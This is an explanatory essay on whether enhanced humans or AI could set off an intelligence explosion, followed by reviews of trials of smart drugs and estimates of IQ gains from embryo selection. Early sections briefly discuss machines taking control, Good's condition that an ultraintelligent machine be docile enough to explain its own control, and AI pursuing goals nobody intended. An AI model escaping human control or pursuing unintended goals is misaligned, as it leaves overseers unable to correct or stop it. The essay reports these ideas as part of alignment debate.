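# Could enhanced minds and AI make intelligence grow faster than civilisation can adapt?

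## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical, rapidly accelerating growth in intelligence, in which more intelligent minds help to produce still more intelligent ones. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965 with computers in mind. Other writers have since suggested that drugs, gene editing or brain implants might also start one. Some have concluded that the change would come too fast for human values and institutions to adapt, and that the outcome would be a disaster. By 2026 several heads of large technology companies were saying publicly that something like it had begun.

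### The terms

Cognitive enhancement means raising the mental performance of healthy people above their normal level, by drugs or other means. A pill that sharpens a good memory is an enhancement, while one that restores a patient's failing memory is a treatment. *Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009) uses the term more broadly, for any improvement to the systems a person uses to handle information, inside or outside the skull. That includes education, caffeine, e-mail and academic peer review. One reason to use the broad sense is that Bostrom and Roache, like Bostrom and Sandberg in *Cognitive Enhancement*, judged that computing had so far done more for people's mental abilities than biology had. But the broad sense blurs the difference between changing a person's brain and giving them a better tool.

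Intelligence amplification means making people more capable through tools, interfaces and networks, with a human still doing part of the thinking. For example, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer. Such a team fits the term because the person still has a say in the move after the program searches, while a program that plays alone doesn't fit, however well it plays.

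A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a program that excels only at chess does not qualify. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) suggests in *The Singularity* that a superintelligence should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This problem is specific to machines, because somebody has to give a machine its aims, whereas a person who takes a drug to enhance their intelligence already has some.

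Psychologists usually express human intelligence as an IQ score. They set the scale so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. About two people in three score between 85 and 115, roughly one in 44 scores above 130, and roughly one in 740 scores above 145. A drug that raised IQ scores by a fifth of a standard deviation would therefore add three points.

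An IQ score ranks a person against other people. Someone with a score of 150 is not 50% more intelligent than someone with 100, and nobody has given a clear meaning to an IQ of 1,000. Bostrom and Roache call the scores an imperfect measure of general cognitive capacity even for humans. Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence, so the tests would stop measuring differences long before an intelligence explosion. Claims about an explosion therefore rely on a looser idea of intelligence that applies to both people and machines. Chalmers says his version of the argument assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, and he grants that a critic might deny either assumption.

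How capable minds become, how fast they improve and who has the capability are separate questions. If selective breeding raised the average IQ by 30 points over three centuries, people would become far more capable without an intelligence explosion. If one company's software went from mediocre to superhuman in a year, the change would be very fast, without any human necessarily becoming cleverer. Thinking faster also may not make a mind more capable. Vinge imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight.

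### From Good to Miller

The worry is nearly as old as the computer. In 1951 Alan Turing expected that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, according to a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). Good, who had worked with Turing on the German codes at Bletchley Park during the war, had a first version of the mechanism by 1959.

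Good (1962) gave a fuller version three years later in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the ordinary baby. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978.

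In the same chapter, Good wrote that if machine intelligence had a ceiling, the main hope of an explosive development in science and the arts would lie with specially bred men and women. He thought there was probably no ceiling, but added that one might exist only until the artificially bred geniuses worked on it. He was already suggesting in 1962 that biological and mechanical improvement could advance each other.

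The best-known statement of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

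Good attached a condition to that last sentence, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the passage often leave the condition out, and Chalmers's quotation stops just before it. The condition is odd because Good supposed that the machine would have to explain to people how to control it, which only helps if it is already fairly docile. This is an early form of what researchers now call the alignment problem.

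Vinge gave the idea its wider range. In an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993, he listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- interfaces between humans and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect itself.

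Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based those dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and noted that only the three computer-based routes depend on it. Biology had no comparable trend, so the forecast gives no date for the biological route. He also thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He had hoped it would be safer too, but could not convince himself that it was.

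Vinge based his expectation of rapid change on a comparison between humans and other animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can work, by living and dying. Humans can run through possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A mind that ran such simulations even faster would have a similar advantage over humans. Vinge argued that beyond that point, which he called a singularity, we would have to discard our old models of how the world works.

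Writers have since used the word "singularity" in several senses. Chalmers distinguishes three: a loose sense, meaning ever faster technological change with unpredictable results; a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity; and a moderate sense, which he adopts, meaning only Good's intelligence explosion. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*, added the prospect of humans merging with their computers.

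In *Singularity Rising* (2012), James Miller, an economist at Smith College, treated both machines and medicine as ways to increase intelligence. *Bracing for an Intelligence Explosion*, a short summary of his case, defines the singularity as the point in time when enhanced intelligence "radically remakes" civilisation, whether or not computers are involved. He sees two main paths, faster chips and cheaper gene sequencing, and he expects smart drugs, brain training and implants to add to the genetic gains. In one scenario from the publisher's description of *Singularity Rising*, drugs for treating Alzheimer's disease and keeping soldiers awake have the side effect of raising the IQ of everyone who takes them, and the economy grows faster.

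Miller treats enhancing minds and building AI as one process because intelligence can be used to increase intelligence, and because nobody can risk abstaining. If eight-year-olds in China, and only in China, were regularly mastering calculus, Miller thinks the United States would almost certainly try anything to raise the IQ of its own next generation. Vinge made a similar argument about automation in 1993, saying that a ban would merely ensure that someone else got there first.

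In 2026 the word "singularity" spread from futurists to technology executives. *Welcome to the singularity*, an article for *Fortune* (Kahn, 2026), collected their announcements. Elon Musk said in January that the singularity had begun, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed in July. In August the founders of the payments company Stripe wrote to their investors that it had started on 1 January. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quoted Vinge and told an International Monetary Fund audience in Bangkok that the singularity was here.

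They do not all mean the same thing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, based his case on AI systems that do work at the frontier of science and contribute to their own development, which is close to Good's mechanism. Stripe pointed to a jump in new companies, with incorporations through one of its products more than doubling. That may be important for the economy, but it is not evidence of greater-than-human intelligence, which Vinge considered the essential part. Without it, he wrote, there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

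### The argument in four steps

Put together, these strands make an argument of four steps.

1. Drugs, other biological methods and AI software can raise intelligence.
2. Greater intelligence helps to produce still greater intelligence, so that its growth speeds up.
3. The resulting change outruns human values and institutions.
4. This would be disastrous.

Numbering the premises of a speculative argument is useful, as Chalmers points out, because it shows exactly what an opponent has to deny and lets readers ask what follows from denying it. His own numbered argument concludes only that superintelligence will arrive "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention. It covers the first two steps and leaves open whether anyone should be alarmed.

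Each step depends on the ones before it and can fail even if they hold. Someone who gave each step a 70 per cent chance, supposing the previous steps to be true, would give the whole chain about 24 per cent. A low figure would not show that the world is safe, because machines and people could both do great harm without an intelligence explosion. The first step also combines claims that have little to do with each other. If smart drugs failed completely, the AI version of the argument would be unaffected.

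Bostrom and Roache observed in 2009 that biomedical ways of raising intelligence had modest but broad effects, while external tools and mental techniques could bring enormous gains in something narrow. General-purpose AI has since made that contrast less sharp. A drug acts on the brain of the person who takes it, but with software it can be unclear whose intelligence has increased. A program may improve its user's work only while the user has access to it, or it may do the work itself and leave the user as before.

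Suppose a safe pill did add ten IQ points. Each person who took it would gain those points only once. For an intelligence explosion, the cleverer pharmacologists would have to find a better pill, and then a better one after that. Whether progress sped up or slowed down would depend on how quickly the next improvement became harder to find. Good's machine could improve on itself more directly, because it is by definition able to design machines well. Human enhancement would take longer, because drugs have to go through clinical trials and genetically enhanced children have to grow up. Machine progress could stall too. Vinge described a scenario in which hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. The world would have very powerful computers, but none would ever become aware. He thought people would probably regard this as a golden age.

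Even real acceleration would not necessarily leave society behind, because it could start from a low level and take many decades. Governments and courts could also use the new intelligence themselves. In 1962, Good expected machines to give political and economic advice, which would be needed to compensate for the overpopulation and unemployment the machines themselves had caused. The time available to adapt would depend heavily on how intelligence was increased. Children with edited genes would go through school and first jobs at the ordinary rate, giving older people twenty years' notice. Vinge, writing about machines, wondered what the world would be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event.

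Last, the change might happen faster than any institution can adapt and still turn out well. Miller allows for a good singularity as well as a bad one, and Clark told the bankers in Bangkok to expect great wealth and potentially great peril. Vinge thought the era after humans could be "pretty bad", and that extinction might not be the most frightening form of it. What would go wrong again depends on whether AI or enhanced people have the capability. With AI, the central fear is a machine whose goals nobody intended. Enhanced people would have recognisably human goals, but the fear is that a small and much cleverer group might harm everyone else. The blogger who published Miller's summary doubted even that, noting that many gifted mathematicians want a quiet life of research.

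Good's view of this last step changed. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In 1998, he wrote biographical notes for an award ceremony, but nobody read them out there. Barrat later got a copy from Good's former assistant. In the notes, Good still expected the machines to take over, because international competition would make them impossible to stop, but he now suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction".

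## How much do existing drugs improve the thinking of healthy people?

Drugs are the most familiar way of trying to raise intelligence, and more healthy people are taking them. *Beyond attention*, an April 2026 paper, cites a global survey in which 14% of the general population had used drugs such as methylphenidate in the past year to improve their mental performance, up from 5% in 2015.

Most of the research concerns three prescription drugs. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine (the active ingredient of Adderall) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. Researchers usually compare them with caffeine. All four can help a healthy person with some mental tasks, but the gains are small in well-rested people, and there is little sign that any of the drugs improves reasoning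 in general.

Students mostly want to know whether the drugs help in exams. *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) describes an experiment in which 75 healthy students studied four short texts for 35 minutes and took an exam on them a day later. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took a placebo on both days. Neither the students nor the experimenters knew who had the drug. The average marks out of 72 were 39.4 for the group given the drug before studying, 40.9 for the group given it before the exam and 37.8 for the placebo group, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

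The paper's title is too strong, though. The students who took the drug before the exam scored about a third of a standard deviation above the placebo group, which would be a respectable gain if it were real. But a trial with 25 people in each group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take nearly 400 people in each group. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

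### How the drugs act

Brain cells signal to one another by releasing chemicals, which they then pump back in and reuse. Methylphenidate blocks the pump for dopamine and, more weakly, the one for norepinephrine, so both chemicals stay active for longer. Dextroamphetamine, a common form of amphetamine, does the same and also makes cells release more dopamine. Modafinil blocks the dopamine pump only weakly, but also affects several other signalling chemicals, including histamine and orexin, which help keep people awake. Caffeine blocks the receptors for adenosine, a substance that builds up during the day and makes people sleepy.

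Dopamine influences how worthwhile an effort seems. In a trial published in July 2025, *Effects of methamphetamine on human effort task performance*, a single moderate dose of the stimulant made healthy adults more willing to work for a reward. The increase was largest in people who normally put in little effort, mainly because the effort bothered them less.

The drugs also counteract tiredness. In *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (September 2025), 11 military student pilots who stayed awake for 24 hours did better on a vigilance test at two and four in the morning when they took modafinil. According to *Doping in chess*, a German article from June 2026, stimulants mainly increase wakefulness and sustained attention, and the memory improvements in some trials probably come from better concentration. The effects are stronger in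 tired people, and enough caffeine works about as well as the prescription drugs.

None of this is the same as raising general reasoning ability, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A stimulant can bring a tired or bored person closer to their best without improving that best. A scientist might get two more good hours out of the day and still be unable to understand anything that was beyond them when they were fresh.

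*Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking*, a 2013 trial in healthy volunteers, found the clearest improvements on the most difficult levels of tests of memory and planning. This could mean that modafinil increased cognitive capacity, but the hardest problems also require the most persistence, so extra motivation could produce the same pattern.

Many researchers think people perform best with a moderate level of dopamine and worse with more or less, so the same pill could help one person and harm another. *Methylphenidate enhances or impairs the cognitive control of Pavlovian bias*, a June 2026 trial with 100 healthy people, fits this idea. It tested how well people keep to what they have learned when cues of reward or punishment pull them the other way. The drug improved or impaired this ability depending on a person's working memory, the capacity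 to hold and manipulate information for a short time. *Methylphenidate Promotes a Frontoparietal-Dominant Brain State Improving Cognitive Performance*, a brain-imaging trial from March 2025, had more favourable results. The drug shifted brain activity towards frontal and parietal regions, and this shift was associated with better performance.

### What the trials add up to

The best evidence comes from reviews that combine trials, since most single trials are too small to settle much. Battleday and Brem (2015), in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects*, reviewed 24 studies from 1990 to 2014. On simple tests, most studies found better executive function (such as planning and self-control), only half found better attention, learning or memory, and a few found worse creative thinking. The benefits were more consistent on longer and more complex tests.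 Side effects were rare. The University of Oxford's *Review of 'smart drug' shows modafinil does enhance cognition* (2015) presented the findings as favourable to the drug.

Battleday and Brem looked at which studies found a benefit, which shows how consistent an effect is but not how large it is. A meta-analysis pools the studies' measurements and usually expresses the result as an effect size, the difference between a treated and an untreated group in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

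*Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (Ilieva, Hook and Farah, 2015) combined 48 double-blind, placebo-controlled studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine, with 1,409 participants in total. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) used 47 studies and analysed methylphenidate, modafinil and dextroamphetamine separately. The last column of the table gives the plausible range for the true average.

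| Meta-analysis | Drug | Ability | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilieva and colleagues | Methylphenidate or amphetamine | Holding back an automatic response | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| | | Working memory | 0.13 | −0.02 to 0.27 |
| | | Memory within 30 minutes | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.38 |
| | | Memory after an hour or more | 0.45 | 0.27 to 0.63 |
| Roberts and colleagues | Modafinil | All abilities tested | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 |
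| | Methylphenidate | All abilities tested | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 |
| | Dextroamphetamine | All abilities tested | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 |

The largest effect in the table, on memory after a delay, is one of the least secure. Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, which inflates the average. When Ilieva and colleagues corrected for this, the effect on delayed memory fell from 0.45 to 0.26, and the effect on working memory from 0.13 to 0.06. The six largest effects on delayed memory all came from one laboratory, which tested only men, at low doses. That laboratory may have found the conditions in which the drug works best, or its results may be unusually high for some other reason.

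Roberts and colleagues found that methylphenidate helped most with recall (effect size 0.43) and sustained attention (0.42), and had almost no effect on switching between tasks. An earlier meta-analysis, which *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites, put methylphenidate's effect at 1.4, so the estimate has shrunk a great deal as evidence has accumulated. It may still be too high, because Roberts and colleagues had to leave out 22 papers for which they couldn't get usable numbers, and many of those papers reported no effect.

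Another meta-analysis, *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer*, found an effect of 0.10, almost the same as Roberts and colleagues found, and concluded that the drug has only limited potential outside sleep deprivation. This is compatible with Battleday and Brem's more positive review, since a drug can have a small effect quite consistently.

Amphetamine is harder to judge. Roberts and colleagues conclude that dextroamphetamine produces no improvement, but their estimate of its effect is the same as for methylphenidate, only less certain. However, Ilieva and Farah (2013), in *Enhancement stimulants*, describe their own trial of Adderall, which was large enough to detect a medium effect. They found no effect on any of their many tests of executive function, memory and creativity.

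Fewer studies compare these drugs directly with caffeine. A pilot trial in men, *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, tested caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil. Caffeine improved sustained attention, methylphenidate improved memory a day after learning, and modafinil had no significant effects. *Pills or Push-Ups?* compares the drugs with exercise, sleep and computer training, and concludes that the drugs are no more effective.

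### What this means in IQ points

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations, or three IQ points, could be worth having. If half the candidates normally pass an exam, raising everyone's score by 0.2 standard deviations would increase the pass rate to about 58%. Ilieva and colleagues similarly argue that a small advantage can decide whether someone is admitted to a school or licensed to practise.

However, converting the effect into IQ points makes the drugs look better than they are. An IQ score combines many different tests. Suppose an IQ test has ten equally weighted parts, and scores on any two have a correlation of 0.5. A drug that raised scores on one part by 0.2 standard deviations, and did nothing for the others, would add about 0.4 IQ points. If it raised scores on all ten parts by that much, it would add about four points. But the meta-analyses cover attention, self-control and memory,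 and don't show whether the drugs help with vocabulary or abstract reasoning. Ilieva and colleagues excluded studies that measured intelligence, and Roberts and colleagues had no category for it.

Another problem is that many of the volunteers are university students, who differ from one another less than people in general do. A gain of a fifth of a standard deviation among students is therefore smaller than the same gain on the IQ scale, which uses the standard deviation of the whole population. The gain also wears off within hours, whereas someone whose IQ is three points higher has that advantage every day, including all the years they spent learning.

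### Two tests on harder problems

Most of these trials used short laboratory tests, which might miss a benefit in more demanding work. In two experiments with tasks closer to such work, the drugs had a clearer effect on how long people worked than on how well they did.

*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used the knapsack problem. The player sees a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and has to find the most valuable selection that stays under a weight limit. An obvious way to start is to take the items with the most value per kilo, but this often misses the best selection because a different combination may make better use of the weight limit. The number of possible selections doubles with each extra item, so people need a system for searching through them.

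Forty volunteers aged 18 to 35 came to the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. They took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil and a placebo on different visits, without knowing which was which. Ninety minutes after each dose, they attempted eight knapsack problems of 10 or 12 items, twice each, with a limit of four minutes per attempt. A computer tracked the total weight and value, so the volunteers didn't have to add them up.

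People tried harder on the drugs. They spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt with methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer with dextroamphetamine, and moved six or seven more items in or out of the knapsack. The increases with modafinil were smaller and could have been due to chance. The time people took per move did not clearly change.

The extra work did not lead to better solutions. People found the best solution in about half of all attempts, and the drugs did not significantly change that. The average value of the selections was very slightly lower on the drugs. The value gained per move fell with all three drugs, by as much as if the problems had become 1.5 points harder on a difficulty scale from 0 to 4.

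That last measure exaggerates the harm, because anyone who makes more moves to reach the same result gains less per move. The first full knapsack that people put together is better evidence of poorer thinking. When they were on the drugs, it had fewer items in common with the best solution, so they seem to have searched more haphazardly from the start.

Bowman and colleagues also found that people who gained more than average per move on the placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs, and vice versa. If that is right, the drugs are worst for people who already do well without them. The study had only forty people, so I would not put much weight on this finding.

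In the same analysis, people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, which is strange because the two drugs act in such similar ways.

*Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues, 2017) tested 39 male chess players. On each of four days, each man took two doses of modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo, then played 20 fifteen-minute games against a chess program adjusted to his strength. On all three drugs, the players thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time. Over all 3,059 games, the drugs did not improve their results.

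The researchers then left out the 183 games that players had lost by running out of time. In the remaining 2,876, players scored significantly higher on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo. *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology, compares the benefit to having the white pieces in every game. Quartz put it at 35 points on Elo, the chess rating scale. A player with that advantage would score about 55% against an otherwise equal opponent.

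Leaving out those games favours the drugs, because they were all losses and the drugs had caused more of them. The researchers also found a benefit when they kept all the games and adjusted for their length, but the drugs had made players think for longer. Still, the benefit may be real in slower chess, or for players who have learned to watch the clock while on the drug. It would then come from spending more time on each move, which players can also do without a pill.

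### Has evolution left room for improvement?

In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig gave a reason to expect disappointing results, described in Scientific American's *Ritalin and Other Cognitive-Enhancing Drugs Probably Won't Make You Smarter*. They argued that natural selection has acted on memory and attention for so long that if more of either were simply better, people would probably have it already. An increase is therefore likely to have drawbacks. Someone who concentrates intensely may fail to notice their own name across a noisy room, or get stuck on a trivial task. A larger brain would require a wider pelvis, which would make running harder.

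One objection is the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over recent decades, which was far too fast for evolution to explain. Hills replied that scores rose mostly in the lower half of the range, and that the cleverest people did not seem to be getting cleverer. On this view, a drug can help people who have trouble paying attention but does little for those already near the best balance.

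Bostrom and Sandberg had answered this kind of argument two years earlier, in a chapter called *The Wisdom of Nature*. They agree that anyone who proposes an enhancement should explain why evolution has not already produced it, but they think there are often good explanations. One is that circumstances have changed. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a serious drawback when food was scarce and is a minor one now. Another is that evolution favours traits that leave the most descendants, while people also want other things, such as to understand physics. A third is that evolution could not produce some improvements, because it works by small steps that each have to be useful, or because it has not had time to adapt us to modern life.

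These explanations suit some enhancements better than others. Staying alert all night would once have used up scarce energy for little benefit, but it helps a pilot on a night flight, so it is not surprising that modafinil helps tired people. If a little more dopamine greatly improved reasoning, it would be harder to explain why evolution had not already raised dopamine levels, since small genetic changes can alter them. A large gain seems more likely to come from a change that evolution could not easily make, or one whose drawbacks were once too great. Trade-offs are therefore a reason to doubt that stronger stimulants would bring large gains, but a much weaker reason to doubt that any drug could.

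### What a much stronger drug would have to do

To matter for an intelligence explosion, a drug would have to improve reasoning about unfamiliar problems in people who are rested, motivated and already very able, because they are most likely to invent the next improvement. It would also have to keep working with daily use. The meta-analyses can't show whether existing drugs do this, because they cover single doses. Ilieva and colleagues found only one study of repeated doses and left it out.

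A trial with about 16 people in each group could reliably detect a gain of one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points. Many trials of the existing drugs were at least that large, so they would probably have detected such a gain in the abilities they tested.

New drugs that act on thinking usually enter trials as treatments for patients. Guy Goodwin, then president of the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology, said in the University of Oxford announcement that regulators would not license modafinil for healthy people, because enhancement is outside their remit. A company that wants to sell such a drug therefore has to develop it as a treatment for an illness.

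*Pharmacological and Mechanistic Interventions for Cognitive Impairment Associated With Schizophrenia*, a September 2025 review, lists many candidate treatments. In a 12-week trial with 86 patients, the Alzheimer's drug galantamine improved verbal memory and scores on one part of a standard IQ test. Miller imagined such a drug raising everyone's IQ as a side effect. In a trial with 15 patients, an experimental compound from Merck improved scores on tests of memory and attention. Neither result shows what the drugs would do for healthy people, who don't have the impairment the drugs are meant to relieve.

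Researchers also test newer drugs in healthy volunteers. *Histamine shapes the neurocomputational dynamics of human learning* (June 2026) studied how 58 people learned after a single dose of either a placebo or pitolisant, a narcolepsy drug that increases histamine in the brain. Like modafinil, pitolisant keeps people awake. A single-dose study cannot show whether it would lastingly improve anyone's reasoning.

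## Could stronger biological methods produce far more capable people?

Existing drugs give healthy people only small gains. Writers who expect biology to produce superintelligence therefore rely mostly on genetics, and some on brain implants. Pearce (2012) argues in *The Biointelligence Explosion* that drugs wear off quickly and that their benefits, if any, don't accumulate. A genetic change can last a lifetime, and later changes can add to it.

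Nick Bostrom ranked the methods similarly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *SRG 4*, an online reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, he thought drugs were probably not very promising and brain implants were unlikely to produce superintelligence. But he thought genetic technologies might one day produce a population whose average member was cleverer than anyone who has ever lived.

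One reason for this optimism is that the helpful genetic variants already exist, so nobody would have to invent a new way for the brain to work. Thousands of common variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, and everyone carries a different mixture of helpful and unhelpful ones. A person with far more helpful variants than chance normally provides might be well outside the usual range. Evolution may not have had time to bring so many together in one person.

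### Pearce's "biointelligence explosion"

Pearce, a British philosopher, expects people to redesign themselves in successive rounds. He thinks choosing or editing children's genes would be too slow, because each round would take a generation and the gains would build up over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. Faster progress would depend on adults editing their own genes. AI programs would simulate the effects of an edit before anyone tried it, and a person who became more intelligent would be better at choosing the next edit. Pearce expects this to begin later this century, slowly at first.

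The neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better, but they also seemed to feel more pain. Pearce imagines a person who copies the change and then alters a second gene to reduce the pain. Each further edit could interact with all the earlier ones, so he thinks people would need powerful software.

The weak point in Pearce's proposal is that it would be hard to tell whether an edit had worked. He accepts that proper human trials would take decades and that ethics committees would probably reject most of them. He expects enthusiasts to experiment on themselves instead, using open-source tools. But a person who experiments alone has no control group. When people retake an IQ test after 30 days, their scores differ by 8 points on average, according to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts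 for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis of genetic prediction, so a lone experimenter could not detect a real gain of three points. Pearce's fast loop therefore needs simulations good enough to replace trials, and nobody can yet simulate how changing one gene would affect a person's reasoning. Many genes also act while the brain is developing, so editing them in an adult might achieve little.

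The people in each round may also not be clever enough to produce the next. In the discussion below *SRG 4*, one reader replaced "machine" with "person" in Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and got an argument for an explosion of human intelligence. Another reader replied that an ultraintelligent wasp could far surpass all other wasps and still be unable to build a simple computer.

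Pearce also expects a good outcome because he thinks intelligence includes the ability to understand what another mind is experiencing. He grants that some sociopaths do well on IQ tests, but he thinks the tests leave out much of intelligence, including this ability. His model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel pain when they see someone else get hurt. He thinks a being with a perfected form of this ability would feel everyone's suffering as its own, and so could not wantonly hurt anyone. He doubts that digital computers could be like this, because he believes they are not conscious. He admits that his theory of consciousness, which relies on quantum effects in the brain, is not mainstream.

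This argument depends largely on how superintelligence is defined. If the definition includes universal empathy, then a superintelligent person will be kind, but people who edit their own genes may want to improve their mathematical ability without changing their empathy. The outcome Pearce considers good may also not be good for ordinary humans. He finds it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want people to continue to exist in their present form, and he considers unmodified human nature the greatest threat to the future of conscious life.

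### How much can embryo selection add?

Embryo selection is a much more modest method, and companies already sell it. Doctors create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and take a few cells from each. A laboratory reads the DNA and gives every embryo a polygenic score, which adds up the variants linked to a trait, weighted by the strength of each link. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. They get the best of several random draws from their possible children instead of a single draw, without changing any genes.

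The expected gain depends on how many embryos there are and how well the score predicts intelligence. Suppose the score has a correlation of r with IQ, so that it explains a share r² of the differences between people. Brothers and sisters share much of their DNA, and only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs within families. This gives a simple formula:

expected gain in IQ points = m × 15 × r ÷ √2

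The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. Dividing by √2 allows for the smaller spread among siblings. The number m is how far the highest of n random draws from a normal distribution lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published the best-known estimates of the gains from embryo selection in 2014. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) explains that they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among the embryos. The formula gives that figure for a genetic score that explains half of all differences in IQ, far more than any existing score explains. The blog post calls the assumption conservative because the IQs of real siblings vary by more, but selection can only use the differences that a score detects.

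Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, tested a real score by randomly pairing the genomes of 919 young Greek men as if they were couples and simulating the embryos each pair might have. The score explained 4.3% of the differences in cognitive ability. Choosing the best of five embryos, a typical number for one round of IVF, added about 2.5 IQ points, and choosing the best of ten added about 3.

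Scores have improved since then. In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics presented a model that the company says explains about 19% of the differences within families. The table shows the formula's results at all three levels of accuracy. The 50% column uses Shulman and Bostrom's assumption.

| Embryos | Score explains 50% | Score explains 19% | Score explains 4.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
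| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.0 | 7.1 |

Choosing from a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain, because each additional embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. The rows for 100 and 1,000 are hypothetical, since doctors can't safely collect that many eggs.

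The formula assumes that the effects of the variants add up, that the parents are no more alike genetically than strangers, and that the chosen embryo becomes a child. Often that embryo doesn't, and the parents have to use their second or third choice. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, allowed for such losses in two groups of IVF patients. With the scores available in 2016, the gain shrank to between 0.4 and 0.7 points.

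Researchers also disagree about how good the scores can get. *Science fictions* puts the most that a score based on common variants could explain within families at 14%, which limits the gain from ten embryos to about 6 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the limit at 33%, or 9 points. Part of the disagreement is about measurement. If a score explains 12% of the differences in the results of a short test, but only 60% of those differences reflect ability and the rest are luck, the score explains 20% of the differences in ability. Nucleus's figure may be above 14% for a similar reason, or because its model uses more variants.

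Even if the predicted average is accurate, one child's IQ could be far from it. Karavani and colleagues describe a favourable case, in which the score explains 15% of the differences in IQ and the parents' own IQs supply the rest of the genetic information. The best of ten embryos from average parents would then have an expected IQ of 106, but 95% of such children would have IQs between 88 and 125, and about a quarter would be below 100.

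A small gain could still matter if very many people had it. If every child gained seven IQ points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from one in 740 to about one in 180. That would roughly quadruple the number of people at the level where much of the best research probably gets done, but it would not produce anyone far beyond the cleverest people alive today.

### What companies sell

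Nucleus launched its embryo service in June 2025 with the slogan "Have your best baby". Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company expects a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The top embryo has an expected advantage of 7.2 points over an average one, almost exactly what the formula gives.

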